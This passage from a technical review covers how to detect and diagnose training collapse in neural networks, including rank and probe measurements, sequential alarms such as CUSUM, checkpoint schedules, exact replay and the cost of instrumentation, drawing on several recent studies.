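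Even a correctly computed rank does not measure what the representations contain. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA on synthetic images, each generated from three known numbers. At every checkpoint, Kakati used a linear model to predict those numbers from the encoder's representations. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the linear model's accuracy rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak.

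Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. Kakati compared runs with and without a decline on eleven measurements that need no labels, and the declining runs scored better on eight of them at every checkpoint after the drop began. The encoders had lost one combination of the three numbers but kept the others readable, so this was not a collapse to a constant. Still, anyone monitoring rank would have seen apparent improvement. Detecting the drop required probe images with known answers, which is a reason to include some labelled examples in a probe set even when training uses no labels.

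The evidence comes from one image generator and small encoders. A different readout might recover the missing information, although all four kinds that Kakati tried showed the drop.

### Why fixed thresholds raise false alarms

The simplest alarm fires when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Hofmann and Mäder counted a stable rank below 1.5 as collapse, but nearly all their healthy networks fell below it briefly near the start of training. Ignoring the first steps avoids these early false alarms, but some can still occur later. Of the ten networks that crossed the threshold in the main study, two stayed below it for only one to three measurements and recovered without treatment.

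Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each check of a healthy run has a 0.1% chance of a low reading and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Requiring four low readings in a row reduces that chance to about one in a billion. Real readings are correlated, so the benefit is smaller, but requiring four would have been enough to avoid an alarm on the two short dips.

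A threshold can also become outdated because the healthy value changes during training. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) argues that no fixed threshold can separate this drift from damage in language models. It also found that damage can raise or lower the rank, so an alarm has to respond to changes in either direction. The paper recommends a sequential test, which accumulates evidence over many readings, with an explicit target for the false alarm rate.

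CUSUM, a sequential test from the 1950s, takes each reading's shortfall from its expected value, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Suppose the expected rank is 20, the allowance is 1 and the alarm fires at a total of 5. A single reading of 17 raises the total from zero to 2, and two readings of 20 bring it back to zero. If the rank instead stays at 18, the total grows by 1 each time and the alarm fires at the fifth reading. The expected value can follow the curve of earlier healthy runs to account for the drift.

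Sequential tests don't help if the measurement is misleading. Kakati applied CUSUM and two similar tests to all eleven label-free measurements. Even the best combinations of test and measurement, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of onset, and they also gave alarms in some runs that had no decline. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest effective rank was no better than taking the last one.

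### Four levels of recording

The smallest useful record is a set of scalars, which are single numbers such as the loss. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) logs each run's loss, accuracy, weight growth and gradient consistency every epoch, plus one early measurement of how many activations are saturated. Researchers can use such a log to find when a sudden change happened and to compare many runs, but not to study a quantity that nobody logged. Some scalars take extra computation, so Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Second-Order, First-Class*, build them into the training step at intervals the user chooses.

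Storing the network's outputs for every probe input lets engineers compute the variance ratio, class diversity or agreement across prompts after the run, and follow a single example through training. A summary such as accuracy may not be enough. In one of Gusev and colleagues' linear networks, two snapshots both had 60% accuracy but very different patterns of scores. Engineers who also store the representations can compute ranks or fit linear readouts. All these results apply only to the inputs in the probe set.

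Summaries of the weights, such as norms and singular values, do not depend on a choice of inputs, but many add little to the ordinary scalars. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and computed fifteen summaries of their weights, representations and gradients. The weight norm, training loss and test loss together predicted most of the variation in these summaries, typically about 90%. They predicted the least variation in the cosine between the gradient and the weights (52%) and the spread of the gap between the two highest scores (61%), so these two summaries would have added the most to an ordinary log in that task.

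Truong also tested whether the summaries could identify networks from separate runs that would respond similarly to further training. Adding the summaries to the three scalars improved the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the part of the summaries that the scalars did not predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. The summaries contained some information about a network's future within its own run, but they could not replace a saved copy of the network.

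A full checkpoint contains the weights and the optimiser's state. The weights alone are enough to measure the network on any input, including inputs chosen later, but continuing the original run also requires the optimiser's state. Adam, for example, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. If gradients are mostly noise, they largely cancel in the average gradient, and a typical step may be a tenth of the learning rate. After a restart with both averages reset to zero and Adam's usual bias correction, the first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, ten times as far.

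Full checkpoints also make experiments possible. Truong restarted training from 114 checkpoints, three times each with normal weight decay and three times with weight decay tripled for 200 steps. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints explained 93% of the variance in the response, and random variation between continuations explained the rest. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53%, so such tests work best over short periods. The test suggested earlier for a lagging encoder, which trains only the encoder from a saved state, also needs a full checkpoint.

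### Events that fall between recordings

Suppose the software records the network every k steps, and something happens that lasts d steps, with d smaller than k. The event is equally likely to begin at any of the k positions between one recording and the next. It overlaps a recording from d of those positions, so the chance of missing it is

1 − d/k.

If a collapse lasts at least as long as the interval between recordings, at least one recording always falls within it. In the addition networks that Lee studied, accuracy collapsed and then recovered within a few hundred steps. Recording every 1,000 steps would miss a 300-step collapse 70% of the time, recording every 400 steps would miss it 25% of the time, and recording every 300 steps or fewer would never miss it. If the same network collapses five times at unrelated moments, recording every 1,000 steps would miss all five with probability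 0.7⁵, or 17%.

An alarm that requires r low readings in a row needs longer events or more frequent checks than one that requires a single reading. If the software checks every k steps, the alarm always catches events that last at least rk steps and never catches those that last (r − 1)k steps or fewer. For an event of d steps between these limits, the chance of catching it is d/k − (r − 1). To be sure of four low readings during a 300-step collapse, the software must check at least every 75 steps.

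*Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) describes a physics simulation that uses a fast approximation of the forces between atoms and periodically checks it against a slower, more accurate model. In simulated water, brief errors appeared in 44 of 189 frames spaced 0.1 picoseconds apart. Checks made every 5 picoseconds, or every 50th frame, missed all the errors for 42% of the possible starting points. If the errors were scattered independently, the share would be about 37%.

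These probabilities matter for temporary events. A lasting collapse will appear in a later recording, but the step at which it began will be uncertain by up to k steps, and the weights from that step may be lost.

### How much checkpoint density matters

Networks often change fastest at the start of training, so saving checkpoints at regular intervals, though simple, can miss early changes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tracked how a model's neurons represent individual concepts, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The profiles changed 2.4 times as much over the first interval as over later ones.

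The checkpoint schedule for the Pythia language models allows for this. It has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Because the early checkpoints are spaced by doubling, they can date an early event to within a factor of two. This let Gopalani and Hu watch repetition rise in the Pythia models, whereas OLMo-2's first available checkpoint came too late to show the rise.

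Pythia's checkpoints are much further apart later in training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used these checkpoints to test whether recent changes in the weights predict the next ones. This required no retraining, but the shortest change the study could examine in Pythia was 1,000 steps long.

Two studies directly tested how results change with fewer checkpoints. *Loss Knows Best* (Alwis, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotation errors in surgical videos. It scored each frame by its average loss over checkpoints from every epoch, assuming that a wrong annotation keeps the loss high throughout training. Some videos had segments with wrong labels, and others had two phases of the operation in swapped order. The table gives the percent chance that a wrongly annotated frame scores higher than a correctly annotated one, so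 random guessing would give 50.

| Checkpoints used | Wrong labels | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Every 2nd | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| Every 2nd in the first quarter of training, then every 5th | 88.5 | 69.7 |
| Every 5th | 87.0 | 62.4 |
| Every 10th | 85.7 | 52.3 |
| Last only | 81.8 | 44.6 |

Wrong labels raised the loss at many checkpoints, so detection still worked well with a tenth of the checkpoints. The effect of swapped phases varied more between checkpoints, and detection with a tenth of them was barely better than guessing. The results of the mixed schedule support saving checkpoints often early in training, since it uses about 28% of the checkpoints but does almost as well as the schedule that uses half.

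Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, recorded the weights of a small transformer every 100 steps, looked for the main directions in which they moved, and then repeated the analysis with fewer checkpoints. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the effect on the outputs changed little, from 3.0 with all the checkpoints to 2.0 with a tenth of them. The directions themselves were less stable. The overlap between the five leading directions and those from the full record (1 means identical) was 0.850 at 200-step spacing, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Honarvar did not record every step, so even the directions found at 100-step spacing may depend on the schedule.

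Neither study involved a collapse, but their results suggest that sparse checkpoints are enough to show that a network has collapsed permanently, and that finding which weights or representations changed first requires much more frequent checkpoints.

### Saving only when an alarm fires

A rolling buffer keeps the last few checkpoints, overwriting the oldest with each new one. When an alarm fires, the software copies the whole buffer to permanent storage, which preserves closely spaced checkpoints only from the period before a problem.

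The checkpoint buffer must reach back further than the alarm's delay. If the software checks a measurement every 100 steps and raises an alarm after four low readings in a row, the alarm fires 300 to 400 steps after the trouble begins. To include a checkpoint from at least 500 steps before the onset, the buffer must cover 900 steps. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, that takes six copies, because five might reach back only 800 steps.

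A damaged run may need an even older checkpoint. *SCOUT* (2026) deals with hardware faults that silently change numbers during language model training. The most recent checkpoints may already contain the damage by the time someone notices such a fault, so SCOUT keeps an older checkpoint that has passed a replay test and restarts from it after a confirmed fault. The same reasoning applies to a slow collapse. In the label-vector experiments of Yao and colleagues, the distances between classes shrank from the beginning, so no short buffer would have contained an unaffected network.

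### Scanning first and replaying later

Engineers who can repeat a run exactly don't have to save checkpoints before they know which ones they need. Truong used this approach for the addition networks. During a first pass of 30,000 steps, the software saved no checkpoints but logged the loss, accuracy, weight norm and a hash of the network's state every 100 steps. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes completely if a single bit of the data changes.

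Truong then selected steps by a fixed rule and trained each network again from the same random seed, saving checkpoints only at those steps. Each time, the software compared the hash, loss and weight norm with those from the first pass and stopped if they differed. The main experiment saved 145 checkpoints from 20 runs, about 2% of the 6,000 points in the scan.

Saving an occasional full checkpoint shortens the replay. With one every 1,000 steps, recovering any single step takes fewer than 1,000 steps of retraining. *SciCheck* (2026) uses such segments to prove to outsiders that a run took place. It hashes all the checkpoints of an epoch and combines the hashes into one using a Merkle tree. The team can't alter any checkpoint unnoticed after publishing this hash. The team then deletes all but a randomly chosen set of segments, which others recompute.

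### What exact replay requires

A replay must repeat everything that influenced the original updates. The batches must contain the same examples in the same order, with the same random crops and other augmentations. SciCheck therefore stores the batch numbers and the state of the augmentation software. Dropout and other random operations must draw the same numbers, so the checkpoint should include the state of each random number generator. The optimiser must start with the same running averages and the same position in the learning-rate schedule.

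The arithmetic must also happen in the same order, because computers round after each operation. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Truong used deterministic versions of such operations and made the software stop with an error, rather than a warning, if an operation had no deterministic version. Even then, a replay on different hardware may give different results. *OVIG* (2026) notes that two honest parties can get slightly different weights from the same starting state.

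*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) slightly changed the weights or Adam's running averages at ten points in the training of a small language model. At a sensitive checkpoint, the next updates differed from the original ones by almost their full length, compared with less than 4% at a stable one. Changing Adam's averages had effects similar to changing the weights, but it changed the loss on new text by less than 0.06. A similar loss therefore doesn't show that a replay has recovered the original weights.

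*ZOCheck* (2026), a method for recovering interrupted fine-tuning runs, checks this by hashing all the weights after every step. Its recovered runs matched the uninterrupted ones bit for bit. A hash shows only whether the weights match exactly. When small hardware differences are acceptable, SciCheck instead measures how far the replayed weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment of training.

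A short trial before the main run can reveal most problems. Truong ran the same continuation twice from each of three checkpoints (early, middle and late) and required the two runs to match exactly in weights, optimiser state and raw outputs. Truong also checked that no restored network shared memory with its checkpoint, because training would then overwrite the saved copy. Honarvar's replay of a small transformer also reproduced every recorded loss and weight.

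### A recording procedure

The following procedure records scalars, probe-set measurements and triggered checkpoints. Its intervals suit a run of tens of thousands of steps in which the shortest event of interest lasts about 400 steps.

1. Before training, compute the loss of the best constant output and choose about 500 probe inputs, with labels if possible. Save the initial weights, the random seeds and the software versions, then run a short stretch of training twice to test for exact replay.
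2. At every step, log the loss and the overall gradient norm.
3. At each power of two up to 64 and then every 100 steps, run the probe set and store its outputs. Compute the collapse measures, including the gradient and weight norms of each layer, and log a hash of the weights and optimiser state.
4. Every 200 steps, add a full checkpoint to a buffer of six. Every 1,000 steps, store one permanently.
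5. After the early constant phase, compare each measure with its range in healthy runs at the same step. If it stays outside that range for four checks in a row, store the whole buffer and run the probe set every 10 steps for the next 1,000 steps.
6. After the run, use the log to find the steps where the measures first changed. Replay from the last permanent checkpoint before them, save the weights as densely as necessary, and compare the hashes with the log.

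## What recordings show that a final test hides

Suppose two digit classifiers both finish training with an accuracy of 10% and a loss of 2.303, the same as the best constant output. One never left the constant phase, while the other classified 95% of the digits correctly halfway through its run and then collapsed. A log of the probe set kept during training shows this difference, which testing the finished networks would miss.

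| Record | Never left the constant phase | Learned, then collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy during the run | about 10% | 95% |
| Output variance ratio ρ | near zero throughout | high, then near zero |
| Checkpoint worth restoring | none | the last one before the fall |

The remedies for a network that never learned and one that collapsed differ and can conflict. If ρ was still growing in the network that never learned, it may only need more time. If ρ was flat, the layer-by-layer records may reveal weight decay or a dead layer as the cause, and engineers would start again with different settings. The network that collapsed had already got past those obstacles, so its engineers can restore a good checkpoint and change what came next, perhaps by lowering the learning rate. Using a lower rate from the start would only delay the network that never learned. In the three-weight network,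 halving the rate from 0.01 to 0.005 lengthens the plateau from 460 steps to 920.

Both histories can occur in one experiment. In a final test, 54 of Dinc and colleagues' recurrent networks would have looked like identical failures, although at least half of those networks had first learned the task. The test would also have missed any collapse from which a network recovered, such as the brief collapses that follow oversized steps.

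### Knowledge that a network gains and loses

Language models whose weights can take only a few values need less memory, but they seem to store fewer facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, measured how many by training small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. They had generated the text themselves, so they knew how much information it contained and could calculate from the loss how much a model had learned. For an attribute with K equally likely values, a model has learned

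log₂K − loss ÷ ln 2

bits per person. Guessing a birth month gives a loss of ln 12 = 2.485 and therefore zero bits. The total over all names and attributes, divided by the number of weights, is the model's capacity.

After standard training, models with 27 million weights, most of them limited to three values, had 9% of the capacity of 16-bit models of the same size, though their final loss was only 0.46 higher. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also measured capacity every 25 exposures (one exposure presents every person's facts once) and found that it had risen before most of it disappeared. The low final capacity therefore may not mean that three-valued weights cannot hold the facts. All six runs ended at 0.12–0.25 bits per weight. In five other runs, where the learning rate stayed at its peak for 90% of training and fell only at the end, capacity finished at 0.38–0.43.

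Because the recording showed a loss during training rather than a limit on storage, the remedy was a different learning-rate schedule, not a different kind of network. The new schedule still left the models with only 24% of the 16-bit capacity, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar do not explain the rest of the gap.

Continuing to train a collapsed model did not help much. After three collapsed models trained for 250 exposures at the original learning rate, their capacity averaged 0.13–0.16. A new model reached 0.27 in the same time, so restoring an old checkpoint or even starting again was better than carrying on.

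These models had not collapsed to a constant output. Paudel and Sheshappanavar scored each part of the biographies separately in 11 collapsed checkpoints and found that the entire increase in loss came from the birth month. The models had never learned to predict the month, but after the collapse they made confident wrong guesses about it. At a loss of 7.2, the formula gives −6.8 bits per person, which offsets the bits counted for facts the model still knows. A different estimate of knowledge, based on compression, showed no drop, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models lost. Recording total capacity shows when the collapse happened, but the separate losses were needed to trace it to the birth month.

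### Better predictions, worse landings

A world model can also become less useful for planning while its loss improves. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained world models on 872 episodes in which people flew a simulated lunar lander. At each step, a planner tried hundreds of 25-action sequences inside the world model, refined the most promising ones and carried out the first action of the best sequence. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Smolyanskiy and Shock count a return above 200 as a perfect landing and one below −100 as a catastrophe.

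Researchers saved the world model every five epochs and had the planner fly 20 episodes with each copy. Five of eight runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Returns rose and later fell while the loss on held-out data kept improving, much as the reward in majority-vote training rises while accuracy falls. No run collapsed with the same eight seeds on Reacher, another control task, where the current observation and action almost completely determine the reward.

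"Collapse" here means a fall in return. Smolyanskiy and Shock report scores, not the action taken in each state, so their results do not show that the failed controllers acted the same everywhere. A lander can crash because it never fires its engines or because it fires them at the wrong moments. The world model had probably not become constant, since its predictions on held-out data were still improving. One could test whether the planner's actions had become constant by giving it a fixed set of varied states and measuring how much its actions agree, in the same way as a language model's agreement across prompts.

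Another of their experiments shows that a score can depend heavily on how software turns outputs into actions. They trained a network to imitate the successful human flights, and it averaged 185.6 when the software drew each action at random from the network's probabilities. When the software always took the most probable action, the same weights averaged −190.2. The human pilots had pulsed the main engine, firing it on 42% of steps. If the network gives firing a probability of 0.55 for a while, random draws reproduce the pulses, but choosing the most probable action fires the engine continuously.

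### The same seed on two graphics cards

With seed 12345 and the same data and settings, training collapsed on an RTX 3080 graphics card but not on an RTX 5090. On the 3080, the smoothed return peaked at 99, and the average over the last ten checkpoints was −32. On the 5090, the peak was 168 and the final average was 158.

The rounding differences that can prevent an exact replay on other hardware may have been enough to change the outcome. The comparison does not establish that the 3080 causes collapse, because seed 777 trained successfully on a 3080. If five runs in eight collapse at random, two unrelated runs will have opposite outcomes 47% of the time. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify which difference between the two runs mattered, and they warn against treating any single run as representative.

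A random seed alone is not enough to reproduce a collapse, so the log should also include the hardware used. Engineers who want to study the collapse need checkpoints from the run in which it happened.

### What offline measurements missed

An alarm based on held-out loss would not have warned of these collapses. Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a better one among offline measurements, which need only the model and the logged flights. They took 27 quantities, such as prediction errors and the model's sensitivity to small changes, and summarised each over a run by its average, final value, largest drop and trend. They compared the resulting 108 candidates with the returns of 17 runs.

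With 108 candidate predictors and so few runs, some will match the outcome by chance. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the outcomes among the runs many times and recording the strongest correlation among the candidates each time. A real predictor should beat almost all of these recorded values, and none of the 108 did. The best candidate had an absolute rank correlation of 0.82, but in 12 new runs its correlation with the outcome was close to zero. In 13 later runs, an alarm with a threshold set using 19 earlier runs caught two collapses, missed seven and went off falsely once.

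Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that offline measurements may miss small errors because they test the model on states from human flights, or on short predictions that start from them. During a landing, the planner's own choices take the lander through hundreds of steps, and errors there may not show up in the logged data. Offline measurements did reveal one weakness. The model predicted a reward of about −80, close to the true −100, when it had just observed a crash, but only −7 to −10 when it had to foresee one. This weakness appeared in healthy and collapsing runs alike, so it cannot by itself explain why some collapsed.

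Monitoring a system that acts therefore requires some tests in which it acts. Returns in these tests varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 80–120, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 18–27. That is precise enough to detect the 3080 run's fall of about 130 points, but not to rank neighbouring checkpoints. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overestimates the quality of the policy selected. One policy trained inside a world model averaged 217 on the episodes used to select it and 190 on new ones.

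The negative result comes from one game and 27 overlapping measurements, so an offline predictor may still exist. Until someone validates such a predictor on new runs, an improving held-out loss is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe to use for planning.

### Forecasts from the first five epochs

Early measurements predicted outcomes much better on simpler tasks. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* covers 23,788 image classifiers, each trained for up to 15 epochs. The runs used three network designs and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation.

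A statistical model then predicted each run's result from those four settings and the first five epochs of measurements. On held-out configurations, it explained 92–99% of the variance in final accuracy. When comparing a failed run with a successful one, it gave the failed run the higher risk at least 99% of the time. Failure meant a final accuracy below a preset level, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, or a loss that became "not a number". Many of the failed networks may therefore still have produced outputs that varied with the input.

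The measurements included two signals beyond the usual loss and accuracy curves. One was the growth of the weight norm since initialisation. The other was the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which for each sampled weight is

|average gradient| ÷ standard deviation of the gradient,

calculated over the batches of an epoch. It is high when different batches push the weight in the same direction.

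The researchers made predictions with and without the two signals, leaving out the four settings both times. The table shows how many percentage points the signals added to the share of variance explained.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Small convolutional network | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected network | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The signals helped in every case by more than chance would explain, but the largest gain was 13 times the smallest. The researchers consider the smallest gains too small to matter in practice. Knowing the settings also helped. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding them to the curves reduced the average error from about 7.5 to 4.0 points of accuracy, while adding the two signals instead reduced it by 2.6 points.

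The forecasts missed 19 of 289 failures in the same group. Most of the missed runs looked ordinary for the first five epochs, then their accuracy levelled off just below the threshold or fell towards chance. Early forecasts are therefore better suited to finding networks that never start learning than networks that learn and then collapse. All the runs in the group were short, and five epochs made up a third of each, so we can infer little from the results about a collapse that comes after 90% of a long run.

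The choice of runs also affects the results. In a second round of sampling, the researchers drew about half the configurations from near the boundary between success and failure. These cases are harder to predict, but sampling them densely may also have put the test configurations close to those used to build the model, which makes prediction easier. The researchers could not separate the two effects.

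In this project, 37% of the ResNet-18 test runs on CIFAR-10 failed, a higher rate than in most ordinary projects. The forecasting model raised false alarms in about 2.4% of the successful runs. If only 2% of runs failed and the model's error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. The researchers therefore recommend showing the forecasts to a person rather than stopping runs automatically.

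They also trained each configuration with only one seed, so they could not measure how often chance decides the outcome. By accident, they had two sets of records for the same 200 configurations, and only 40 pairs matched exactly, which suggests that chance sometimes matters. The mismatches were concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. They attribute these mismatches to differences in how graphics processors carried out the calculations.

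### Grouping whole trajectories

Engineers who have recorded many runs can check whether the runs all took the same route. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, such as norms and average singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of moving to other states. Fitting the model means searching for the states and probabilities that best explain the recorded sequences, with a penalty on extra states to keep their number small. Drawing the states as points and the moves between them as arrows gives a map of training.

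In 40 runs of a small transformer learning modular addition, some went straight from the initial state to a low-loss state, and others passed through one or two states on the way. The direct route was the fastest. The weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on that route, and by either less or more on the slower ones. All 40 runs of ResNet-18 on an image task followed the same path, but when Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and skip connections, the random seed affected the route.

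Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and if time spent there is associated with slower convergence. This label describes a delay but does not explain it, because if a network visits a state only before it converges, a longer stay there means later convergence almost by definition. They also say that their regression does not forecast convergence from early checkpoints.

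Before fitting, Hu and colleagues rescale each statistic within each run to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When a network is stuck and its weights hardly move, this rescaling magnifies their tiny fluctuations until they look as large as the changes in a healthy run, so the log should also keep the original values.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied training maps to language models. They extended the Pythia suite to 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across most seeds, but final accuracy hid other differences. On multiple-choice tests, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In all but the largest size, accuracy also dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which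 a final test would not have shown.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs, those whose final accuracy was more than 2 standard deviations from the average for the same model size and task. They found two, both with 410 million weights, and these were the only runs with sudden loss spikes. Their other methods identified the same two runs, and their training maps showed early signs of the instability. Two unstable runs of one size are too few to estimate how often such signs would appear in healthy runs.

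This rule for finding outliers works only when failures are rare. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly, neither can be more than 2 standard deviations from the average, because the failures themselves lower the average and widen the spread. If five of eight fail equally badly, as could happen with the lander, each is at most 0.8 standard deviations away. Comparing runs with the constant baseline, or with earlier healthy runs, avoids this problem.

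### Leaving out the runs that failed

Some analyses exclude collapsed runs, often because the quantity being studied, such as final accuracy, is meaningless for a diverged network. In the telemetry study, 1,893 of the 23,788 runs (8%) diverged, and the 92–99% of variance explained applies only to the others. The researchers tested failure prediction separately, but they also had to exclude runs that diverged before the forecast, and most divergences came in the first epoch.

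Excluding collapsed runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose ten runs with a low learning rate all reach 85% accuracy, while of ten with a high learning rate, six reach 90% and four collapse to 10%. The high learning rate looks 5 points better if we count only the runs that didn't collapse, but its average over all ten is 58%, which is 27 points worse. No run scored close to 58%, so the clearest report gives both the failure rate and the accuracy of the runs that didn't collapse.

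One of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's three largest 16-bit models crashed, and they left it out of the average they compared the low-bit models against. They reported that including it would have raised the three-valued models' share of the 16-bit capacity only slightly, from 5.8% to 6.1%. The crash also suggests that the instability is not unique to low-bit weights.

A run that never reaches the required accuracy also has no convergence time. Dropping such runs would make the settings that caused them look faster than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they record that those patients survived at least until then. Similarly, a run that has not converged after 10,000 steps can count as taking more than 10,000.

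Studying only a collapsed run can also mislead, because any two quantities that drift over time can appear closely related within one run. In an earlier version of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock argued from a single collapsing run that they could predict returns. Their measure estimated how much of the model's predicted reward depends on things that future observations can reveal, and in that run its correlation with the return was −0.71. Across further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79, with positive and negative values among both healthy and collapsing runs, and they withdrew the claim.

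### What happened first and what caused it

A recording can show when a collapse happened, in what order things changed, and whether the network recovered. The order can rule out some causes, since a change that comes after the collapse cannot have started it. In the lander runs where Smolyanskiy and Shock could compare the timing, their measure usually turned 90–155 epochs after the return did, too late to be a warning or a cause.

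The first change to appear in the recordings is only a candidate cause, because two measurements can respond to the same process at different speeds. If all of a classifier's scores shrink to a tenth of their size, their variance falls to 1% of its former value, but accuracy stays the same. Accuracy may fall only later, when noise becomes larger than the remaining differences between scores. The drop in variance would then be an early warning without being a separate cause. If two changes occur between the same two checkpoints, their order is unknown.

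Wang and colleagues studied the Pythia checkpoints and found that the predictability of weight changes shifted at different times in different parts of the network. These shifts did not correspond to any single event in the loss curve. When a shift coincided with something other researchers had reported, they noted the match but did not claim a mechanism.

In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's standard schedule, the learning rate falls gradually, and their 27-million-weight models collapsed when it was between 0.0001 and 0.00016. The recordings could not show whether the falling rate or the time spent near those values was responsible, so the researchers copied healthy checkpoints and trained the copies at fixed rates. All eight copies held between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed within 410 exposures, which showed that collapse did not require a falling rate. Both copies held at 0.0004 were still stable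 after 500 exposures.

Gradient noise was another possible explanation. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so if noise were the cause, halving the batch size should have made the model collapse at a lower learning rate. The model collapsed at the same learning rate as before, although this test was run only once.

They then tested why the failure affected the birth month. In one recorded run, the output weights for the months began to grow as the learning rate entered the dangerous range. This growth could have been a cause or a side effect of the failure, so they changed the training data to help decide which. Neither of two models collapsed when the biographies left out the month, or when the person's first name determined it. Two models still collapsed when the biographies kept the date but lost about as much other information. Replacing the birth date with an unrelated, unpredictable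 tag brought capacity back down to 0.13 in both models. With two seeds per version, these tests are better evidence for the effect's direction than for its size.

In models trained from scratch, lowering the learning rate of only the output layer prevented the collapse, but lowering the input embeddings' learning rate did not. The interventions, guided by the recording, showed that an unpredictable word and the updates to the output layer were both involved.

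Smolyanskiy and Shock's interventions were less conclusive, and the cause of the lander collapses is still unknown. They had paused and restarted their first collapsing run at epoch 300, which reset the optimiser's running averages. The restart did not cause the collapse, because an uninterrupted run with the same seed and type of card also collapsed, and a similar reset did not make the seed 777 run collapse. They also suspected that the part of the model that predicts reward relied too heavily on the model's memory of earlier steps. When they removed its access to that memory, returns still fell from a peak of 108 to a final average of 15.

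## What it costs to instrument a training run

Most explanations of a collapse depend on measurements recorded during training, and recording them uses resources even when nothing goes wrong. A team needs extra computation to take the measurements, communication to combine them across processors, storage to keep them, and staff time to build the system and respond to its alarms. A small network on one graphics processor (GPU) needs no communication, but on thousands of GPUs, combining the measurements can take as long as the training itself.

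### Extra computation

Running probe inputs through a network costs less than training on them. A training step includes a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much arithmetic. A measurement that needs only outputs therefore costs about a third as much per example as training does. With 500 probe inputs and training batches of 512, measuring every 100 steps adds

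500 ÷ (3 × 512 × 100) = 0.33%

to the computation. With batches of 32, the same schedule adds 5.2%.

Other measurements reuse numbers that training computes anyway. Software normally keeps only the sum of the gradients over a batch, but the gradients of individual examples can help identify a blocked gradient. For an example with a single position, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product gaᵀ, where a is the vector that enters the layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. Its length is ‖g‖‖a‖. If both vectors have 4,096 entries, software can compute this length from 8,192 numbers without building a matrix of 16.8 million. For a text, the gradient is the sum of such products over all positions.

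*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) used this structure to store a compressed copy of every example's gradient during training, so that it could find which training examples had influenced a prediction. The main test fine-tuned Pythia-1B on an A100 GPU with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Logging added 2.6% to training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. About two-thirds of Traceprop's overhead came from curvature statistics, which someone checking for collapse would not need.

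On Pythia-6.9B, the overheads were 11.3% and 27.0%. That test also used 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, so Nautiyal does not attribute the increase to model size.

### Why many small measurements are slow

In a large run, each GPU processes part of the batch or holds part of the network. To obtain one layer's gradient norm, the GPUs perform a collective operation, in which each contributes a number and the software combines them. Combining n metrics one at a time takes roughly

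n(α + s/B),

where α is the delay in starting an operation, s is the size of each message and B is the transfer rate. Suppose there are 3,000 metrics of 4 bytes each, α is 5 milliseconds and B is 10 GB per second. The start-up delays add up to 15 seconds, although sending the 12,000 bytes takes only about a millionth of a second. Packing all the numbers into one message reduces the total to about 5 milliseconds.

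Synchronisation also makes every GPU wait for the slowest one. If each of 6,144 GPUs independently has a 0.01% chance of a delay at a given step, at least one is delayed in 46% of steps.

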